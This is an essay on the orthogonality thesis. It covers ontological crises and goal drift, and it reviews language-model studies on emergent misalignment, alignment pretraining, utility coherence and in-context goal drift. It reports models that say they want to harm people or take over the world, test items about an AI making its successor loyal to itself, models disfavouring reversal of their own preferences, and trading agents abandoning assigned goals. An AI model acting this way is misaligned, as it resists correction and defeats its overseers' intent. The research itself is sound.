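Human Iterations' *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, a blog essay, suggests that a mind may be able to do radical science only if its values are open to change. When their picture of the world changes, some people collapse or join a cult, but most carry on, which the essay attributes to their lack of a single, fixed utility function. A person getting coffee in the morning weighs things differently from the same person in the evening. People also simulate each other's perspectives and absorb parts of them. A disturbing discovery therefore affects many versions of the same person, and some cope better than others. These versions gradually merge again, leaving the person with slightly different values.

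If this is the only way through an ontological crisis, then any mind that can do radical science must have values that are free to drift. The essay assumes that an AI could rapidly become powerful enough to take over only by doing pioneering science, such as solving protein folding or modelling human minds. Such an AI would therefore have drifted away from paperclips before it became a threat. A machine that rigidly kept its paperclip goal would be too poor a scientist to understand people, and they could notice it in time and destroy it.

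The essay concedes that this may seem like "cold comfort", since the AI might drift to another alien goal before it consumed everything. It would still greatly restrict the orthogonality thesis, because no highly capable scientist could keep a fixed, simple goal for long.

But the essay gives little reason to think that drifting is the agent's only option. De Blanc's agent resolves its small crisis with an explicit translation. An agent could also keep its old model alongside the new one, using the new model to predict results and the old one to judge them, much as an engineer who accepts relativity still designs bridges with Newton's laws. The agent couldn't use the old model to rank plastic and wire, but it could pick a translation arbitrarily and stick to it. That would settle the crisis without making the agent any more open to later changes.

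Later work has also undermined one of the essay's examples. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has largely solved protein structure prediction without any change to its goal. However, AlphaFold is a narrow tool, so a system that had to model human minds would be a better test.

### Goals that a mind cannot represent

Some minds are too simple to have certain goals. A worm with 302 neurons avoids places too hot or too cold, but it has no concept of a job, so it can't want one. Some critics think this refutes the orthogonality thesis. They add that every agent is smaller than the world it lives in and has to compress what it knows, so some concepts will be too large for any mind, however intelligent.

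Defenders conceded most of this from the start. Besides the demands on memory, Bostrom noted that an agent may not have a motive unless the motive is integrated with how it makes decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. For example, a worm that stored a description of a job in its neurons would still not want a job. Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis excludes goals that are infeasible to compute, which can include goals whose concepts are too large.

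Armstrong avoids the lower limit by making his claim only about highly intelligent agents. He argues that one can always make an agent stupider, so only the intelligent ones are in doubt. This overlooks the fact that reducing a job-seeker's intelligence to that of a worm would also destroy the wish for a job. But his claim about highly intelligent agents doesn't depend on this argument.

The lower limit would disappear if observers could describe an agent's goal in their own terms. They could then say that the worm's goal is to spread its genes, because natural selection favoured worms that did. But by the same reasoning, a growing ice crystal has the goal of spreading its structure. A goal of this kind is not something the agent wants.

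An agent's surroundings also limit which concepts it has. Archimedes was clever enough to understand postage stamps, but he could not have had the final goal of owning a complete collection of them, because nobody had thought of stamps. He might have invented the concept, but he had no reason to. An environment with few concepts therefore rules out a great many goals even for brilliant agents, which is another reason to reject the all-environments reading.

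### Goals as signs

Nicolas Villarreal argues for a closer connection between intelligence and goals in *a semiotic critique of the orthogonality thesis*. Semiotics is the study of signs, and on his account a sign gets its meaning from its relations to other signs. An agent's goal is a sign in its mind, so any new knowledge that the agent can use in its plans changes what the goal means. His example is a program that has learned to find a yellow piece of cheese in a maze. If someone makes the cheese white, such a program may go after yellow objects instead of cheese-shaped ones, because its training never separated the two. (The clip maker has the same problem with shape and material.)

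Villarreal then imagines a superintelligent version of the program. It would realise that the maze is part of a computer game, that the cheese is a digital object, and that it could get its yellow cheese by having the game recreated. He concludes that its goal has become far more complicated, and that a very intelligent agent can't have a very simple goal if it can represent its knowledge in complex ways.

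One commenter on the essay replied that, seen from the outside, both programs want yellow cheese, and the more intelligent one merely has a richer conception of it. Another suggested that new knowledge might change how a goal relates to other ideas without changing its meaning. These replies are convincing for this example. If all useful knowledge changed the goal, someone who loved cheese for its own sake would acquire a new final goal on learning that the local shop had changed its opening hours. The developmental reading would then be false, but for a trivial reason. A change of meaning matters only if it affects how the agent ranks outcomes, as it does with plastic and wire.

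Villarreal also argues that an AI operating among people will learn their language because it is useful, and that the words people use to discuss what they should do reflect human values. He therefore expects the goals of such systems to correlate with those values. He thinks an AI in Yudkowsky's imaginary culture of pebble sorters would be much more likely than other AIs to care about pebbles. When a commenter asked which way greater intelligence would push an agent's goals, Villarreal could not name a direction, but said that agents of similar intelligence in similar environments will tend towards similar final goals. He expects some exceptions, including destructive ones.

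This is a claim about what is likely, so it is compatible with the possibility reading. It may be true of systems that learn from human writing, but the argument from language doesn't establish it, because a spy can learn the enemy's slogans to predict what the enemy will do without believing them. Similar intelligence also seems to add little to the claim. If a culture gives its members goals, it should give them to quick and slow learners alike. Goals would then differ between environments but be nearly independent of intelligence within each one, as they were among the two hundred agents.

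### What settles the translation

Whether the developmental reading holds depends on what determines an agent's new goal when its concepts change. The old goal might determine it, if that goal contains more than the old model made explicit. For example, the agent may have valued clips as things that hold paper together, and would have ranked plastic clips above wire ones if shown both. In that case, the agent only discovers what it already wanted, and the developmental reading holds. But if its whole goal consists of a value of 1 for "clip" and 0 for everything else, there is nothing more to discover.

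Alternatively, reason might determine the translation, so that all good reasoners with the same old goal and the same two models would reach the same new goal. De Blanc's criterion aims at something like this. Learning would then add something to the agent's goal. Strictly speaking, this would refute the developmental reading, though in a way that people could predict. The third view requires agents with different goals to converge, and this would not make them do so. An agent that wanted to get rid of clips, and translated by shape, would value the three objects at −1, −1 and −0.2, and would still be exactly opposed to the clip maker.

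Finally, the translation might depend on accidents of the environment. One copy of an agent might first encounter plastic clips in an office and another bent wire in a scrapyard, and the two might end up with different final goals. In such cases, the developmental reading would be false and the strongest form of the environment claim would be true, but the possibility reading would be unaffected.

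An experiment could help decide between these answers if the agent is artificial and people can copy it. The experimenters would lead many copies to the same new model by different routes, varying the order of the examples and the words other agents use for them. They would then repeat this with agents of other designs that had made the same choices under the old model.

| Result | Likely explanation | Developmental reading |
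|---|---|---|
| Copies disagree after different routes | Accidents of the environment | False |
| Copies agree, but other designs disagree | Something in the original agent, perhaps an unstated part of its goal | Probably safe |
| All designs agree | A concept that carries over, or reason filling a gap | Safe in the first case, strictly false in the second |

The result would probably depend on the goal. A goal about temperature should survive almost any route, whereas a bare goal about clips probably would not. If so, defenders of the developmental reading would have to restrict it to goals whose concepts carry over. They could instead claim only that learning never removes a preference the agent already had, since the clip maker prefers a steel clip to nothing under either translation. But this weaker claim fails for the missionary, who used to prefer a saved soul to a lost one and no longer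 believes in souls.

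## What language models show about the sources of goals

The experiment with copied agents requires agents that people can build, copy and train in different ways. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, come closest. Developers can change the text a model learns from and then measure both what it can do and what it tends to do. No existing model is a superintelligence, so this evidence doesn't test the possibility reading for superintelligence. It helps show how independently goals and capability vary in existing systems, which matters for the other readings.

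### Training text and context

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. Its epistemic environment has two parts, the first of which is its training text. In pretraining, a program adjusts the parameters until the model predicts a huge collection of text well. In post-training, developers adjust them again, using examples of good answers or ratings of the model's own answers. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, often on a few thousand examples.

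The second part is the context, which is all the input the model has when it answers: the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the user's messages, any documents, and whatever the model has already written. The context doesn't change the parameters, so its influence normally ends with the conversation.

Training shapes a language model's goals, but it also supplies most of what the model knows about the world, and stores it in the same parameters as everything else. The context can supply evidence, but it can also contain a goal, as when a system prompt includes an instruction to maximise a fund's profits. The same text might therefore inform a model, instruct it or change its dispositions, depending on whether it appears in training or in the context. The first view would fit language models better if training fixed only their utilities and the context supplied only their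 evidence.

### Pretraining on stories about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models come to behave like the AI systems described in their training data. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, small by current standards. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they replaced documents about AI, roughly 9% of the collection, with other text. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and film plots. AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

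Tice and colleagues then asked the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered the situations in only 2,671 of the questions. The models chose the bad action at the following rates before post-training.

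| Pretraining text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, without AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The stories of good behaviour had by far the largest effect, which extended to situations they did not describe and lasted through post-training. After identical post-training, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest answers, the model trained with these stories chose the bad action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained with ordinary text. The stories of bad behaviour had a smaller effect, which post-training reversed, so that model ended up behaving better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away when a model has seen a lot of it.

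Capability changed much less. On seven standard tests, the post-trained model trained on ordinary text averaged 49%, and the one whose training text included stories of good behaviour averaged 45%, though the gap was 11 points on a set of easy science questions. This is good evidence that tendencies can vary widely at roughly equal capability, at least in small models. It also supports the claim that an agent's epistemic environment shapes its goals, since about 1% of the training text produced the difference in tendencies.

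It is less clear whether these tendencies are goals. The questions measure how the model predicts an "AI assistant" will act, and a model trained on thousands of stories about well-behaved assistants will predict good behaviour. But a language model acts by predicting what the assistant does next, so this objection is weaker than it seems. A bigger problem is that choices between two options may be poor evidence of how a model would behave in long tasks, which models this small cannot do. Tice and colleagues could train each model only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

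The synthetic documents only describe how AI systems behave. If they changed a model's existing goals, as library books might change a reader's, the result might count against the developmental reading. But a model trained on the documents from the start has no earlier goal to lose. A better test is the version trained on them only in the last 1% of pretraining. After post-training, it chose the bad action about 15% of the time, nearly as rarely as the version trained on them throughout (13%).

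However, training differs from reading because a reader can judge a book by their present goals, whereas a training program changes a model's parameters directly, however the model would have judged the text. Training is more like secretly giving Gandhi the pill. The result therefore shows that a model cannot protect its tendencies from its trainers, but not that an agent that learned the same things for itself would change its goals.

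### Narrow examples with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write computer code with security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to code, the resulting model also said it wanted to harm people or take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment". Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result and tried the same thing on 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

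Both copies learned to write code, so the difference between them comes from the kind of code. But only two of the 12 models became clearly worse in both training runs, and those two models had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became clearly worse in one run. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became worse. This is less surprising, because advice that endangers patients already resembles the harm that the sentences test for.

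Their most useful result for the orthogonality thesis is that models learned to write insecure code before their behaviour elsewhere got worse. The researchers saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that behaved no worse than its secure counterpart. On average, that copy had already learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached this level after 8 of 40 steps, and its behaviour elsewhere deteriorated only afterwards. The skill and the broader tendency can therefore be separated, at least in this case, even though the same examples produced both. They could not be separated in training on medical advice, where no copy learned 90% of the task without becoming misaligned.

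Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured capability alongside behaviour. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 sets of examples and tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, leaving out prompts on the subject of the training. If a model behaves badly at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, the shift is

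Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B to almost nothing for Qwen3.8-27B. Control copies, which learned good answers to the same prompts, hardly changed.

Six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of their original scores on tests of science, arithmetic and following instructions. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, lost 1.7 points but had a shift of 0.31. The two extreme cases are harder to interpret. Ministral lost 6.7 points, so some of its bad answers may be due to incompetence. The fine-tuning method may have reached too few of Qwen3.8's components to have much effect. All eight models gave incoherent answers more often after fine-tuning, in one case by 27 points, and the behaviour scores exclude those answers.

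The models between these extremes roughly fit what free variation predicts, since they include pairs with nearly the same abilities and very different behaviour. But the experiments cover only a small part of the space of goals. Deceiving and insulting people are familiar from human writing, and none of the studies produced a model devoted to making paperclips. The results better support the claim that capable models can be good or bad than the claim that they can have almost any goal.

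Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible (r = 0.67 across 13 models), while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility. Both could be right, because the correlation depends on models with more than 200 billion parameters and the second study had none above 70 billion. The same text can also have different effects on models with different starting states. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

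Fine-tuning probably did not give these models a new final goal, so it is safer to say that it changed their tendencies. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that narrowly fine-tuned models contradict themselves when asked the same question repeatedly. An agent that wanted people harmed would presumably be more consistent, or would hide its aim consistently. Domingues and colleagues discuss one possible explanation, which is that fine-tuning strengthens a villainous character the model had already learned to imitate. The pattern of villainy also varies between models. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley's original questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours.

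### Whether values become more alike with scale

The third view predicts that more capable agents will have more similar goals, and Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found something that looks like this. They made 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Models do not always give the same answer twice, so Mazeika and colleagues represented the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

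P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The more accurately the fitted utilities predict a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

This accuracy rose steadily with scale. Circular preferences became rarer, appearing in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples for the largest models. The utilities of more capable models were also more similar to each other. The larger the model, the more it disfavoured futures in which its own strong preferences would be reversed. This fits goal-content integrity, but Mazeika and colleagues stress that it does not show that models resist such changes.

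If these preferences are final goals, the statistical reading is false for current models, because the range of goals narrows as capability rises. The reason for the narrowing doesn't affect this conclusion, but it matters a great deal for the third view. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models converge because they learn from overlapping text. Some of the preferences do not look like moral insight. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life.

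Noise may also explain part of the trend. If two weak models share a preference but answer many questions more or less at random, their fitted utilities will look less alike than those of two strong models with the same preference that answer reliably. Values would then seem to converge as models get stronger, even if the models had only become more reliable.

Other researchers dispute that coherence rises with scale. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and had models choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives. Each pairing of an outcome with an alternative was one test, for 3,000 in total. A model passed a test if it never became less likely to choose the outcome as the outcome improved.

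| Model | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |

Time to reason helped all three models, but the largest was less coherent than the middle one. The test is strict because a small dip at any of six steps counts as a failure. If the steps were independent, a score of 74% would mean getting about 95% of them right, and 59% would mean about 91%. The models are therefore less erratic than the scores may suggest. Still, the table is evidence against a steady rise in coherence with size. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* calls the question unsettled and mentions a study in which random error made up a growing share of models' mistakes as the models became larger and reasoned for longer.

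A model's stated preferences may also have little to do with what drives its behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven newer models have orderly preferences: utilities fitted to some of their choices predicted about 94% of the rest. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who could not see the offer compared the two versions.

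The version written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models were capable of better work, since what they wrote after a plea for effort won 77% of the time against work written without one. They also took some account of the sponsor, because they wrote worse when the money would go to something plainly harmful. The simplest explanation is that a preference in Mazeika's sense is a consistent answer to a question about value, which need not be a goal. The models may instead not have believed the sponsor was real, or may have cared about the outcomes without connecting them to the quality of an essay.

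Research cited in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) weakens the case against the statistical reading. Different models stated nearly identical values, much more alike than people's, but their behaviour often diverged from those values. Similar training would explain why the models give similar answers, and those answers may not be evidence that their goals are similar too.

### Goals that come from the context

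A model can also receive a goal in its context and then abandon it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models act as portfolio managers at a simulated investment firm. The system prompt gave each model a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then received emails and news articles that contained arguments for profit but no instruction to change its goal. The drift score is the share of the budget that the model invests in line with its goal in a run without this pressure, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

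When the prompt simply told the model to maximise profits, and the model faced pressure to cut emissions, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. With the two goals swapped, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Drift fell sharply when the prompt added that the assigned goal was the model's only goal. A harder test told the model to pursue profit first, as a means to reducing emissions later, and then to switch. This is a small version of Armstrong's hostage case, in which an instrumental goal becomes a final one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of seeking profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back almost perfectly after 64.

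Arike and colleagues think models drift mainly because they copy patterns in their context. When they replaced a model's earlier actions with meaningless strings, it drifted more as the number of strings grew. Filler text of the same length had much less effect. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with models released mostly in 2025. All except GPT-4o mini resisted the emails and articles almost completely for 30 rounds. But when models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 rounds, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting when not set to reason first, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. When the models took over after 32 rounds of a temporary goal and 10 more in which GPT-4o mini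 should have switched back, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money to match it, but did not sell the old shares.

The record of bad trades shown to GPT-4o mini contained no reason to abandon the goal. The second view describes these cases better than the first, because the context changed what the models did without giving them relevant information. The effect is also much larger than the average effect of nudges on people, although 30 rounds of someone else's decisions are a much stronger influence than a sign on a delivery screen.

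The models' final goals may not have changed. If a model's only lasting tendency is to continue its context plausibly, then the system prompt and the record of trades are both just evidence about what should come next, and drift doesn't change that tendency. Even if the assigned goal counts as final, copying a pattern doesn't make a model better informed, so the drift is more like the hostage's conversion than like learning from a library. Both cases are compatible with the developmental reading. Arike and colleagues also point out that they tested only goals from prompts, and that goals from training might behave differently.

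In another experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually went on seeking profit, while the version of Claude that reasoned before acting usually switched. The first two models had sought profit only because an earlier prompt told them to, but someone who saw only the last ten rounds might conclude that making money was their firm final goal.

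### Separating capability from training text

Larger models usually learn from more text, and most models learn from much of the same web text. So when values change with capability, it is hard to tell whether the capability or the text caused the change. Tice and colleagues controlled the text but used only one size of model, while Mazeika and colleagues compared many sizes of model whose training text they did not control.

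An experiment could vary both by training models of three sizes on three versions of the same collection of text. The versions would agree on every fact and differ only in what the characters in a small share of the documents want. In the "thrifty" version, characters who have to choose between saving money and saving time would save money. In the "hasty" version they would save time, and the third version would leave such choices out. A harmless preference like this is a better test than kindness because post-training does not push models hard toward either choice.

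Each combination would need about three runs from different random starting points to measure the effect of chance, or 27 runs in total. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours on H100s, a type of advanced AI chip. At that rate, the whole experiment would take about 540,000 chip-hours, though smaller models would need less and larger ones more.

A larger model may also absorb more of whatever its text contains, so size does not measure capability alone. The researchers could check for this by instead making some models more capable through extra training in mathematics and programming, which has little to do with thrift or haste.

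Researchers would also need better measures of goals than questionnaires. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found serious limitations in using surveys to measure models' cultural values, and asked whether the results reflect the model or the survey's design. There would be more convincing evidence that a model has a goal of saving money if it did so in long tasks on unfamiliar subjects, however the tasks were worded, and worked harder when success would save more.

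The table gives three possible results, with invented figures for how often the models save money.

| Small models: thrifty text, hasty text | Large models: thrifty text, hasty text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 30% | 70%, 30% | The text sets the goal and capability makes no difference |
| 60%, 40% | 90%, 10% | More capable models absorb the goals in their text more fully |
| 70%, 30% | 85%, 80% | Capable models converge, because of reasoning or because of the text they share |

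The first result would support the statistical reading and the third would count against it. The second is more complicated. If half the models learn from each text, half of the choices at each size save money, so knowing only a model's size doesn't help you predict which option it will choose. But among models that learned from the same text, knowing the size helps a lot. This is the reverse of the pattern in the two hundred agents, where intelligence and goals were related overall but independent within each environment.

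The third result would interest defenders of the third view but not satisfy them. If the invented documents made up only 1% of each collection, the models would still share the other 99%, which might itself favour thrift. The researchers could then rewrite a much larger share of the text and train the models again. The large models should settle at a different point if shared text caused the convergence, and at the same point if good reasoning did. Some doubt would remain, because nobody can train a language model without human language, which may carry human values. Agents that learn in simulated worlds without text would be a useful check, if people could make them capable enough.

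Researchers could also use the finished models to test the developmental reading. They would give new facts about money and time to some copies in the context and to others through further training. The facts would have to leave the cost and duration of every option unchanged. Otherwise, a model that prefers saving money might choose differently just because it had found a cheaper plan. If that preference disappeared when the facts were only in the context, and copying could not explain the change, that would be evidence against the developmental reading. If it disappeared only after further training, the evidence against the reading would be weaker, since the training might have replaced the goal directly.
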